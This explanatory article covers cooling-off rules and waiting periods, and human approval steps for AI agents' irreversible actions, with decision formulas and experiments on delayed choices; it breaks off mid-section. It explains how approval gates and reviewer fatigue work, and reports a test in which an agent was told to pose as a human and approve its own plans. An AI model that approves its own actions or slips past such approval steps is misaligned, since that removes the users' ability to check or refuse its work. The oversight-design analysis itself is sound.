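# Deliberate Friction Before Irreversible Decisions, and Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions

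## What deliberate friction is and how approval steps on AI agents work

Deliberate friction is a delay, question or extra step that someone adds on purpose between wanting to do something and doing it. Legislatures add it by making couples wait for a divorce, and software designers add it by having a program display "Are you sure?" before emptying the trash. It best suits steps that people cannot easily undo, where a pause might let a temper cool or leave time to check a price. Whether such friction improves decisions is an old question. A newer question is whether requiring a person to approve irreversible actions by AI systems that act on people's behalf reduces error, or whether people mostly tire of the prompts and start rubber-stamping, that is, approving without any assessment that could have led them to refuse.

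The cooling-off period for doorstep sales is an everyday example of deliberate friction. If a salesperson persuades a homeowner on a Monday to buy a new roof, the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Cooling-Off Rule normally gives the homeowner until midnight on Thursday to cancel for a full refund, without giving a reason. The seller must explain this right at the time of the sale and provide two copies of a cancellation form. The rule doesn't cover home sales under $25, sales made entirely online or by phone, or any sales of real estate, insurance or securities. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, the law professor Jeff Sovern explains that doorstep buyers get special treatment because the seller picks the moment and usually brings a single product, so the buyer has nothing to compare it with. Sovern found the choice of three days somewhat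 arbitrary.

Claude Cowork is an everyday example of human approval of an AI agent's actions. In this product from the AI company Anthropic, the model Claude works through tasks on a person's files and apps. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude cannot permanently delete files until the user selects "Allow" in a prompt. The prompt appears even in a mode named "Skip all approvals".

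The homeowner is reconsidering their own choice, while the Cowork user is judging an AI agent's proposal, perhaps the twentieth that afternoon. The default, meaning what happens if the person does nothing, also differs. By default, the homeowner gets the roof and the Cowork user keeps the files.

### Before, at and after the commitment

The main kinds of friction fall at different points on one timeline, with the commitment itself (signing, paying, pressing "delete") in the middle.

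| Point on the timeline | Kind of friction | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Waiting period: an enforced delay before a commitment takes effect | Depends on the rule: the commitment takes effect when the delay ends, or only if the person comes back |
| At | Active choice: a procedure with no default, in which the person must state a choice before anything happens | The procedure stays where it is |
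| At | Confirmation prompt: a question about whether to go ahead with a step that someone has already chosen or proposed | The step does not happen |
| After | Undo: a command that restores the earlier state | The step stands |
| After | Cooling-off right: a right to cancel, for a limited time, a commitment already made | The commitment stands |

Undo and cooling-off rights are friction only in a slightly loose sense, because they don't slow a person down before the decision. They belong on the line because a designer who can offer a dependable undo has less need for a prompt.

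The borders are also blurry. Some mail programs let people "undo" a sent message by holding every message for a few seconds, which is really a waiting period. Contract law has a similar ambiguity. Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, a survey of European law, pointed out that a contract made at a distance has to be in force during the cooling-off period, because the buyer needs delivery in order to inspect the goods. A doorstep contract is better left without force until the period ends, since otherwise the seller could demand payment while the buyer was still thinking. National laws vary widely on this. A doorstep contract on Mankowski's model comes close to a waiting period, except that the buyer has to do something to get out.

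### From a proposed action to an executed one

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps. For example, it might read a folder, run a program on what it finds, and email the result to a colleague. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. An approval step comes between this request, known as a tool call, and its execution. It pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses its next action or, in some systems, its plan.

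An example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a standard for connecting models to tools, shows the sequence. A user asks an agent to clean up old files, and the model responds with a call to a tool named delete_file. Because the tool is labeled "destructive", the user's application shows a dialog listing the files before running anything. If the user agrees, the code deletes the files and the model receives the result; otherwise, the call never runs. OpenAI offers developers the same mechanism. A developer can mark a "cancel order" tool as needing approval. The agent can still decide to cancel an order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call.

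Labels of this kind are unreliable. A developer can falsely label a tool "read-only" when it deletes files, so the Model Context Protocol defines labels as hints that applications should not trust unless they trust the source. Many tools have no labels, and the standard treats these as potentially destructive by default, though applications vary in how strictly they follow it.

Most commercial agents have some form of approval step. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval steps in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined as of April 2026. In a separate count, they found that 16 of the 21 let users set boundaries in advance, such as which folders an agent may touch.

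### When to ask: the rule in Magentic-UI

A system that asked for approval of every scroll and click would be useless, so each system needs a rule for when to ask. Microsoft Research published a fairly complete rule in July 2025 in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The prototype passes every proposed action through an "action guard" before executing it.

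The developer first gives each type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user for a yes or no. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button is maybe irreversible, because the same click can open a menu or place an order, and for this middle group a language model acts as judge. The judge reads the proposed action along with the history of the task and considers four things:

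- whether the action could affect the user's safety or security in the real world
- whether it could cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo
- whether it touches data integrity, privacy or significant system state
- whether it could affect other people or outside organisations in any impactful way

A single yes is enough to require the user's approval, and the judge is instructed to ask the user when unsure. The agent needs approval to click a button that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase, but not to type a harmless search query. Typing sensitive information into a page also requires approval, so the rule covers more than irreversible actions. The judge only decides whether the user gets the chance to refuse an action, unlike an automated reviewer, which is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

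Approval steps depend on the agent being unable to approve its own actions. Mozannar and colleagues also tested this by telling the agent to open its own control page, pose as a human and approve its own plans. The system blocked the page's address.

Magentic-UI also asks for approval before it starts work. It shows the user a plan, a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept. If the agent has to replan midway, it needs approval again. In one of the paper's examples, an employee wants a shuttle to work the next day. The employee corrects the booking link and clarifies the pick-up spot at the planning stage, then approves the booking itself at the action stage.

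Approving a plan and approving a single action catch different mistakes. A plan shows where the whole task is heading, and a misunderstanding is easier to fix then than after the agent has worked for an hour. But a plan only describes the work, so a user who accepts the step "Create a CSV file from the paper metadata" has not seen the code that will run. A prompt about a single action can show exactly what is about to happen, but only for one small piece of the task at a time. Not every product offers both. When Claude works in a side panel of the Chrome browser, Anthropic has it skip the plan and ask before each action, and the user can allow the action once, deny it, or allow everything on that website. The last option effectively sets a rule for actions that nobody has proposed yet.

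### Reversibility comes in degrees

The main reason for an agent to ask first is that an action is hard to undo, and some actions are harder to undo than others. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and suggest a policy for each. For instance, an agent may take a restorable action and report it afterwards, but should never take an R4 action on its own. They set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

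A file under version control (software that keeps earlier saved versions) will often meet all three. Even so, undoing a change can cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a later edit changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit erased the later edit in all four variants of the file. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later one, but when both edits fell on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged.

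Deleting a database that has a backup is further along the scale. Someone with the right access has to restore it, the service may be down in the meantime, and anything entered after the last backup is lost. An action falls into R3, "hard to recover", if recovery needs a human or an outside process.

The classifications differ on sent emails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which uses four classes, classifies a sent email as compensable because the sender cannot unsend it but can send a correction, much as a traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message, because a backup cannot undo disclosure. The first approach suits an email with the wrong meeting time, which a one-line correction can fix, and the second suits a customer list sent to a stranger, where the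 disclosure is permanent.

Ratings depend on judgment even within a single scheme. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 of the tools in the pair's own catalogue. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Sufi was the only reviewer and approved most of the ratings in batches, so the results don't measure how often people in general would disagree, but they suggest that a label like "irreversible" depends on assumptions about who is watching and who can repair the damage.

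For approval purposes, an action can be defined as irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense or effort. Examples include sending a message and deleting data that has no backup. Such actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put them at 0.8% of tool calls on the company's public API.

### What counts as helping

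The easiest effect of friction to measure is a change in what people decide, such as fewer sales, divorces or deleted files. But a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. If ten out of a hundred roof buyers cancel, we can't tell from the count alone whether they never needed a roof or will have leaking ceilings next winter. Sludge, which is friction that burdens people without improving their decisions, also changes behaviour, because some people give up on filling in a form.

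An unchanged decision is also ambiguous. Few buyers seem to use their cooling-off rights. Sovern told Marketplace that this could mean the rights do no good, or that sellers offer better deals because they know buyers can back out.

So a study needs a standard from outside the decision. It can ask people later whether they regret what they did. This respects their own values, but people may make peace with a bad purchase, and a survey of buyers misses everyone who decided not to buy because of the delay. A cleaner test is to count dominated choices. An option is dominated if another available option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, a loan is dominated if the same loan is available at a lower rate. Making fewer dominated choices is an improvement almost regardless of what people want, but dominated options are hard to identify outside a laboratory.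 A study of a law can look at harmful outcomes such as deaths, which matter more than questionnaire answers, but a count of those outcomes leaves out the harm that delay does to people with good reason to hurry.

For a person checking an agent's work, the natural standard is errors caught, and it takes three numbers to describe. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the reviewer refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer refuses. Prevalence is the share of all the actions put to the reviewer that are harmful or unauthorised. Take an invented reviewer who sees 1,000 proposed actions:

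| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 12/20, or 60%. The false refusal rate is 49/980, or 5%, and the prevalence of harmful actions is 20/1,000, or 2%. This reviewer is right 94.3% of the time, but someone who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when harmful actions are rare. The reviewer makes 49 needless refusals to stop 12 harmful actions, which is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about four times as much damage as a needless refusal, before counting the time it takes to read a thousand prompts.

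A catch rate of 60% is plausible. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants saw 238 prompts for overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and refused 142 of them. But a reviewer who refuses almost everything would also have a high catch rate, so a study has to include legitimate requests to tell whether reviewers are careful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) did this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions.

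The share of actions that are harmful affects how well results from an experiment carry over to ordinary work. If the invented reviewer saw 500 harmful actions and 500 legitimate ones, with the same two rates, 92% of its refusals would be correct. If only 2% of the actions were harmful, about 20% of its refusals would be correct, and the other four in five would block something the user wanted.

The catch rate also covers only the actions that reach the reviewer. If a rule like Magentic-UI's sends 90% of harmful actions to a person, and the person refuses 60% of those, the approval step as a whole stops 54% of all harmful actions.

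## Why a pause might help, and when it should not

A waiting period can help only if something relevant changes while it lasts. Someone who wants the same thing on Thursday as on Monday, for the same reasons, will make the same decision. The main theories differ on what changes during a pause, and therefore on which pauses should work.

### Passing emotion

The folk advice to sleep on a decision assumes that strong feelings fade. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin turned this into a theory in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Their theory of projection bias holds that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far, so they expect to feel later much as they feel now.

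One of their examples is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers told the snack would come straight after lunch, when they would be full, 42% of those who were hungry when asked chose an unhealthy snack, against 26% of those who were already full. When hungry workers expected to be hungry again at delivery, 78% chose an unhealthy snack, so the hungry workers did adjust for being full next week, but not enough.

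In the formal model, a person's prediction is a weighted average:

predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × current value

With α = 0 the person predicts perfectly, and with α = 1 they expect to feel tomorrow exactly as they do today. Suppose a tent costs $120 and will last 100 days, each worth $1 on average, so it isn't worth buying. But on a sunny Saturday, a day of camping feels worth $2. A shopper with α = 0.5 predicts $1.50 a day, values the tent at $150, and buys it at a loss of $20.

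On a wet Tuesday the same bias would make the tent look worse than it is. The two mistakes don't cancel out, because a shopper who wrongly walks away can come back, while one who wrongly buys is stuck with the tent. Over ten visits, a single overenthusiastic day is enough to cause a mistaken purchase. This is a reason to add friction to the irreversible option but not to the reversible one.

Projection bias predicts that a pause will work if it outlasts the feeling and the person then has a real chance to decide again. Some feelings pass quickly. In a study that Loewenstein and his co-authors cite, the will to live of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care changed by an average of 30% within 12 hours. A three-day pause would help much less with an infatuation that lasts a year.

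The theory also gives a reason to prefer a wait before delivery over a right of return afterwards. People become attached to what they own, and they don't predict how much. In one experiment, owners of a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85 and guessed that owners would ask $4.39. A buyer who plans to return an item if it disappoints may underestimate how hard it will feel to give it up.

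### Present bias and time to think

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. Unlike a passing emotion, it does not fade during a pause. If a restaurant makes diners wait ten minutes before they order dessert, they still choose between cake now and health later when the wait ends, and the cake is just as tempting. Choosing in advance, say at breakfast, should help if diners cannot switch later. Loewenstein and colleagues also doubt that present bias explains many regretted purchases of durable goods. It explains buying potato chips better than buying a tent, because most of a tent's benefits come long after the day of purchase.

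If a wait before an immediate choice does make people more patient, something other than present bias must explain it. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, in *Waiting to Choose*, propose that the wait gives people time to imagine the future. In their model, a person knows exactly what an option offers today but has to simulate what it will offer later. Each simulation is noisy, so a sensible person moves the estimate towards what is typical. If the noise is as large as the spread of possible values, one simulation moves the average forecast halfway from typical to true, and a second moves it two thirds of the way. Further thought therefore makes a good future outcome look better and a bad one look worse. The researchers designed their experiments to separate this effect from present bias.

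This account implies that the length of a pause matters less than what people do with it. Someone who spends the time scrolling through their phone runs no simulations. After two years of thinking about a divorce, a person has little left to simulate, and the wait is mostly a burden.

### Information that arrives before an irreversible step

Waiting can also benefit a calm and rational person. Arrow and Fisher showed this for land use in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People who keep a forest this year can still clear it for farmland next year, but they cannot undo the clearing. If they will learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, keeping it has extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

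The homeowner with the persuasive roof salesperson can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The roof costs $10,000 and cannot be returned. An inspector is coming next week, and there is an even chance that she will find the old roof failing, which would make a new one worth $18,000, or sound, which would make it worth only $4,000. Signing today yields an average gain of $1,000, so signing looks sensible. But a homeowner who waits will buy only if the old roof is failing. That is a gain of $8,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $4,000 on average. The option value is the difference, $3,000. In symbols, with V for the roof's uncertain value and P for its price:

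option value = E[max(V − P, 0)] − max(E[V] − P, 0)

where E means "the average over what might happen". The result is never negative, because a person who learns something useless can ignore it.

Without the inspector, the homeowner knows nothing new after a week, so the average gain is still $1,000 and the option value is zero. Fisher (1997) states explicitly in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. So a pause should help most when it's tied to a source of information, such as an inspection or a rival quote, and lasts long enough for that information to arrive.

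Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of global warming, where postponing action avoids spending that society could never recover but allows warming that it could never reverse. The chapter also describes an early attempt to measure option value for tropical forests in Costa Rica. The option value was positive, but it mattered considerably less than the forests' ordinary value.

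### Escape from a seller's pressure

A pause also lets the buyer reconsider without the salesperson present. If buyers overestimate how long their current mood will last, sellers gain by putting them in a good mood and asking for a signature before it fades. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that cooling-off laws weaken this incentive because a customer who later cancels costs the seller money. If so, a law could work well even with hardly any cancellations, as Sovern suggested. It should also help most with sales that the seller initiates and least with purchases that the buyer has planned.

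Sellers can also respond by changing their prices. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) models a single seller whose customers may be enthusiastic one day and indifferent the next. If the law makes customers confirm a purchase after a wait, only those who are enthusiastic both times will pay a high price, so the seller may cut the price and serve everybody. With a right of return, no customer keeps something they regret, but the seller can charge those who stay enthusiastic everything the product is worth to them, which leaves them no better off than if they had bought nothing. Michel and Stenzel found that neither policy always helps consumers, and neither is always better than the other.

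### Who should bear the delay, and whose judgment counts

Any rule that slows down people who are about to make a mistake also slows down people who aren't. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer and colleagues (2003) proposed a standard called asymmetric paternalism, under which a rule is attractive if it greatly helps people who make errors and does little or no harm to everyone else. Suppose that 5% of buyers would each lose $1,000 without a pause, and that the pause costs each of the other 95% $10 in inconvenience. Averaged over all buyers, the benefit is $50 and the cost is $9.50. If the inconvenience were $60 each, the average cost would be $57 and the rule would fail. A cooling-off right passes this test more easily than a waiting period because a satisfied buyer can ignore it.

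The standard appeals to people who distrust regulation, since it doesn't require anyone to believe that most people choose badly. Someone still has to decide what counts as an error, and the usual answer is whatever the person later regrets or reverses. But the later judgment may not be the better one. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a grueling course of chemotherapy to gain three months of life, compared with 42% of current cancer patients. If the healthy respondents fail to see how precious a day becomes when few are left, their calm judgment is the mistaken one. Waiting can also weaken courage as well as anger. A person who has finally resolved to leave a violent spouse may lose their nerve during a compulsory wait, and it would be strange to treat that change of mind as the wiser decision.

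Asking for the same choice twice is only a partial defence of waiting periods against the charge that they favour one self over the other, because the status quo wins whenever the two selves disagree. That is fine for someone considering a tattoo but bad for someone trapped in a marriage. The charge is weakest when the later self knows more. A homeowner who now has an inspector's report has a better claim to be heard than one whose mood has merely changed.

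### Reviewing someone else's proposal

Most of these arguments fail when the decision is whether to approve an AI agent's action.

A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder has no strong feelings about the particular command that deletes 412 files, so they don't need time to cool down. The exception is a user who gave the instruction in anger, for example to delete every photo of a former partner. That user is reconsidering their own choice, and projection bias applies to them as it does to any buyer.

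The approver is usually looking for an error in someone else's proposal, which is more like proofreading than reconsidering what they want. They have to compare the action with what they asked for and notice, for example, that a folder name is wrong. Waiting an hour won't correct the name, and an approver who missed the error on a quick glance can miss it again on a second one.

A pause also does not usually bring new information by itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, used "independent learning" for the situation that Arrow and Fisher studied, in which knowledge about the consequences arrives as time passes, whatever anyone decides about the land. With a pending command, usually nobody learns whether the files have a backup until someone checks. If a colleague is due to reply about whether the files are still in use, the approver should wait until the reply arrives.

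An agent's description of an action can make a dangerous step look routine, even though the agent isn't working on commission. Present bias also still encourages people to approve without reading, because reading the command is tedious now, approving gets the work moving now, and any loss comes later and probably won't come at all. Greying out the "Allow" button for five seconds doesn't change this trade-off, since the command is just as tedious to read after the wait.

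The strongest argument for a pause is that it gives the approver time to deliberate. An approver who spends a five-second pause picturing the folder after the deletion may well spot a problem. So a delay before approval helps only if it brings scrutiny or information, and designers can often require either directly, for instance by having the approver look at the list of files.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

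Scrutiny takes time, so it makes sense to ask how likely harm must be before a prompt is worthwhile. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, an early software agent that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted the service, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks, including the drawback of bothering the user needlessly.

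The same reasoning works for approval. Let p be the prevalence of harmful actions among those put to the reviewer, d the catch rate and f the false refusal rate. Let L be the loss from a harmful action, r the cost of wrongly refusing a legitimate one, and c the cost of the reviewer's time and attention for each prompt. Compare asking with simply letting the action run. With probability p the action is harmful, and the reviewer then saves L with probability d. With probability 1 − p it is legitimate, and the reviewer then wastes r with probability f. Every prompt costs c. Hence

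net benefit per prompt = pdL − (1 − p)fr − c

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even prevalence:

p* = (c + fr) / (dL + fr)

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived this result for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Their "testing threshold" is the probability of disease above which a diagnostic test is worth doing. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a version with exactly the same form as the result above, with the test's sensitivity in place of the catch rate and its false positive rate in place of the false refusal rate.

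Suppose a prompt costs $0.50 of someone's attention, a harmful action costs $10,000, and the reviewer never refuses a legitimate action. A reviewer who catches 15% of harmful actions is then worth asking if at least 1 prompt in 3,000 concerns a harmful action. If the reviewer catches only 5%, at least 1 prompt in 1,000 must concern one. The table adds a more careful reviewer, and a second column in which reviewers refuse 5% of legitimate actions at a cost of $20 each. All figures are illustrative.

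| Catch rate | Break-even with no wrongful refusals | Break-even with 5% wrongful refusals at $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 12,000 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 15% | 1 in 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 330 |

Even a poor reviewer can be worth asking when the potential loss is large, which is the best argument for approval steps on irreversible actions. Making an action reversible lowers L. If a backup reduces the loss from $10,000 to $50, a reviewer with a 15% catch rate and no wrongful refusals is worth asking only if at least 1 prompt in 15 concerns a harmful action. At $20 each and a rate of 5%, wrongful refusals add only $1 to the average cost of a prompt about a legitimate action, but that triples the share of prompts that must concern harmful actions for the reviewer to be worth asking.

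Pauker and Kassirer also derived an upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat without testing. The counterpart for agents is forbidding the action outright. With a 15% catch rate and the wrongful refusals in the table, asking for approval is the best policy only if between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 460 of the actions are harmful. It is better to let all the actions run if fewer are harmful, and to block them all if more are. With a 5% catch rate, asking is never the best policy, because the reviewer also refuses 5% of legitimate actions and so does no better than refusing at random.

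The formula treats d and f as fixed, but they can change. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan makes this point about medical tests that return a score. The best cut-off depends on how common the disease is, and changing the cut-off changes the test's sensitivity and false positive rate. A human reviewer who has heard about a recent disaster will probably refuse more actions, both harmful and harmless, so both d and f will rise.

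### Why asking less often can catch more

The catch rate may also depend on the number of prompts. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 actions in a month, ten of them harmful. A tired reviewer who is asked about all 3,000 catches 5% of the harmful ones, or 0.5 on average. Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only the 300 riskiest actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones, and the catch rate rises to 15% because there are fewer prompts. The reviewer now catches 1.2 harmful actions on average, despite never seeing two of the ten. The cost of the reviewer's attention falls from $1,500 to $150. These numbers are also invented, but asking about fewer actions catches more harmful ones whenever the share of harmful actions that the filter sends to the reviewer, multiplied by the new catch rate, exceeds the old catch rate. In this example, the product is 0.8 × 15% = 12%, compared with the old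 rate of 5%.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same trade-off in more detail. The reviewer is perfect up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that floor at the 65th review. Turan tested this reviewer on 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, using a risk score to decide which ones to send for review. At this capacity, sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while the best policy sent 64% of all actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 50, sending every action let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while the best policy sent 72% of all actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones.

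About two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the percentages don't apply there. Turan also assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, and trials of hospital and software prompts are a better guide to how quickly attention weakens. The result also depends on how the filter selects actions. If it picked 300 of the 3,000 at random, the reviewer would see only one in ten of the harmful actions, and would have to catch more than 50% of those, instead of 5%, to catch more than by reviewing all 3,000.

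## Experiments that make people wait before deciding

Researchers can make one group wait before deciding and let another decide at once, so any difference between the groups' decisions comes from the wait or from chance. In most of these experiments, the wait lasts between a few seconds and a day, and the decisions are about small sums of money, dull chores or phone apps.

### Seeing the options before the wait

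Imas and colleagues tested whether a wait makes people less myopic, meaning less inclined to choose something pleasant now that leaves them worse off later. They paid 122 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, $20 each for about three hours. The workers counted the zeros in tables of digits, at roughly a minute a table, and decided how to split the work between two one-hour periods. Postponing work usually increased the total number of tables. At the steepest rate, a worker could count 40 tables in the first period, 60 in the second, or some mixture. The session lasted equally long either way, so a worker who postponed everything at that rate counted 50% more tables just to have free time sooner.

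The groups differed in when they saw the options, when they chose and when the work began:

| Group | Average number of tables in the first work period, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Saw the options, chose, and started work at once | 30.4 |
| Saw the options, waited an hour, then chose and started work | 35.4 |
| Saw the options and chose at once, but started work an hour later | 31.6 |
| Waited an hour, then saw the options, chose and started work | 29.1 |

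When people waited an hour after seeing the options, they put 17% more work in the first period, and the share of choices that put all the work in that period rose from 46% to 73%. Waiting an hour before seeing the options had no such effect, so getting used to waiting isn't enough to produce it.

Present bias can explain only a little of this effect. The workers who planned an hour ahead had no immediate work, so the appeal of a free hour right now could not sway them. Yet they assigned only 1.2 more tables to the first period than the workers who started at once, about a quarter of the effect of waiting. They lacked time to think, because they had to choose as soon as they had seen the options. Imas and colleagues conclude that waiting worked better than planning because people used the hour to picture the two work periods.

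Nobody recorded what the workers were thinking about, though, and many spent their free time cooking, reading or watching television. A partial check comes from the version in which postponed work didn't grow. There the choice was between 40 tables now and 40 later, so picturing the future should have made little difference. The workers who had waited still chose to do 3.9 more tables at the earlier date, though this effect doesn't differ significantly from zero or from the effect in the other versions. So the wait may also have made people keener to get the work over with.

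A repeat with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where they could not use phones or talk, gave a similar effect of 14%. Right after choosing, the participants answered three trick questions they had not seen before the wait, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Those who had waited did no better, averaging 2.00 correct answers against 1.97 for the others. Waiting seems to help people with the particular decision they can think about in the meantime, rather than make them more careful in general.

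### The flour coupons

Imas and colleagues then tested the idea at a small grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food there. The coupon was worth one bag on the first day it was valid and another bag for each day the customer held on to it, up to five. Some customers could redeem the coupon straight away, and 25% of them took the single bag. Among those who had to wait a day before the coupon became valid, only 9% did.

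The comparison is harder to interpret than in the work experiments. Customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, while everyone else had to come back in any case. People who doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later also had a reason to take their flour immediately. The result held when the researchers accounted for trust, access to food and distance from the shop, but they accept that these checks may not rule out these other explanations.

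The wait also doesn't seem to have got people more flour overall. Among customers who passed up the single bag, those who had faced the compulsory wait cashed in 0.73 days sooner than the others. Imas and colleagues point out that these customers are hard to compare, since anyone who resisted an immediate bag was probably patient to begin with. Averaging over everyone in each group avoids this problem. Moving 16% of customers from one bag to at most five raises the average by no more than 0.64 bags per person. But 91% of customers held out, and their cashing in 0.73 days sooner reduces the average by about 0.66 bags, so on these figures the average customer gained nothing.

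### Refusing an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who can accept or refuse. If the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers, apparently out of anger, so the game is a convenient way to test whether a pause lets anger cool before an irreversible decision.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play an ultimatum game for €10. Half of the pairs played with no delay. In the other half, the responder saw the offer, filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes, and then answered. With the delay, acceptance of €1 offers rose from zero to 66%, and of €2 offers from 16% to 75%. The questionnaire's topic (favourite colours, logic puzzles or social justice) made no detectable difference.

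These are very large effects for a ten-minute wait, but each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a much larger online experiment, with 1,250 participants. Proposers could split ten units evenly or keep eight and offer two. Responders answered at once, then learned they could change their answer a day later. In one version, each unit was worth €1 in cash. In the other, each unit was a lottery ticket worth €1 on average, with a chance at one of six €500 prizes.

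With lottery tickets, refusals of the unfair offer fell from 27.7% to 20.5% after the day's wait. With cash, they fell from 42.6% to 39.4%, which could be chance. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes feel high, but their evidence is thin. Of the 112 people offered two lottery tickets, 11 switched from refusing to accepting and three switched the other way. Of the 94 offered cash, nine switched to accepting and six to refusing. The lottery result passes a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall in refusals. In a two-sided test, the probability of getting such an uneven split by chance would be about 6%, just over the usual 5% limit. Everyone answered twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of waiting a day from that of being asked again.

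The online results differ from those in Maastricht partly because the experiments were designed differently. Grimm and Mengel delayed people's only answer, much as a waiting period does. The online responders had already answered and had to go back on that answer, which people may be reluctant to do. The groups also differed greatly before any delay, with 57% of the online cash players accepting €2 out of €10 straight away, against 16% in Maastricht, so a small sample may have exaggerated the effect of the ten-minute delay. Imas and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment with other games, in which Andersen and colleagues found that time for reflection did not change how people shared money with someone who had no say, or how they behaved when they could gain by cheating.

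It is also unclear whether accepting a low offer is the better decision. If only money counts, refusing is worse, since €2 is better than nothing. But a responder may be willing to give up €2 to stop a greedy stranger from getting €8. Of the 40 people who first refused the cash, 31 refused again a day later, which looks more like a settled view than a fit of temper. However, one player who changed their mind said they had first refused in order to retaliate against the proposer, and had then decided more rationally.

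Nobody was rushing the players, so Grimm and Mengel ask what the quick decisions reveal if the slow ones show people's true preferences. Their results also suggest that proposers can gain from the delay. At the acceptance rates they measured, a proposer who wants only money does best by offering €5 to someone who answers at once and €1 to someone who has to wait. People's readiness to refuse in anger protects them from bad offers, and a pause weakens that protection.

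### Whether other people trust a delayed decision

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) tested whether people interfere less with a decision that someone has slept on, as they might if they thought a night's reflection made decisions better. It asked 2,702 people in a US survey to make rules for a stranger, who would face 25 boxes and earn $20 for each one opened, but lose everything if an opened box hid a "curveball". The participants could cap the number of boxes the stranger could open. Some learned that the stranger would decide at once, and others that the stranger would see the rules one day and choose the next.

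Participants set an average cap of 17.4 boxes for an immediate decision and 17.7 for a delayed one, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect. Yet they expected the delay to change behaviour. They guessed that the average player would open 12.2 boxes at once but 11.1 after a day, which is closer to the 9.6 they thought right. In another group, participants could choose whether to impose the one-day wait, and 39% did. Their caps were no looser than those of participants who didn't, so they added the wait to the cap rather than substituting it.

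Grossmann's results are about the people who make rules, and they don't show whether a day's thought leads to better choices. Only four people played the game. More caution isn't clearly an improvement here either. A player who wanted the highest average winnings would open 12 or 13 boxes, so participants who hoped a delay would lead players to open fewer were acting on their own preference for safety.

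### The delay, the message and the way out

Real interfaces usually combine a delay with other features. For example, when someone opens an app they have chosen to use less, the phone app one sec makes them wait briefly, shows a message that prompts them to think, and offers a button to cancel.

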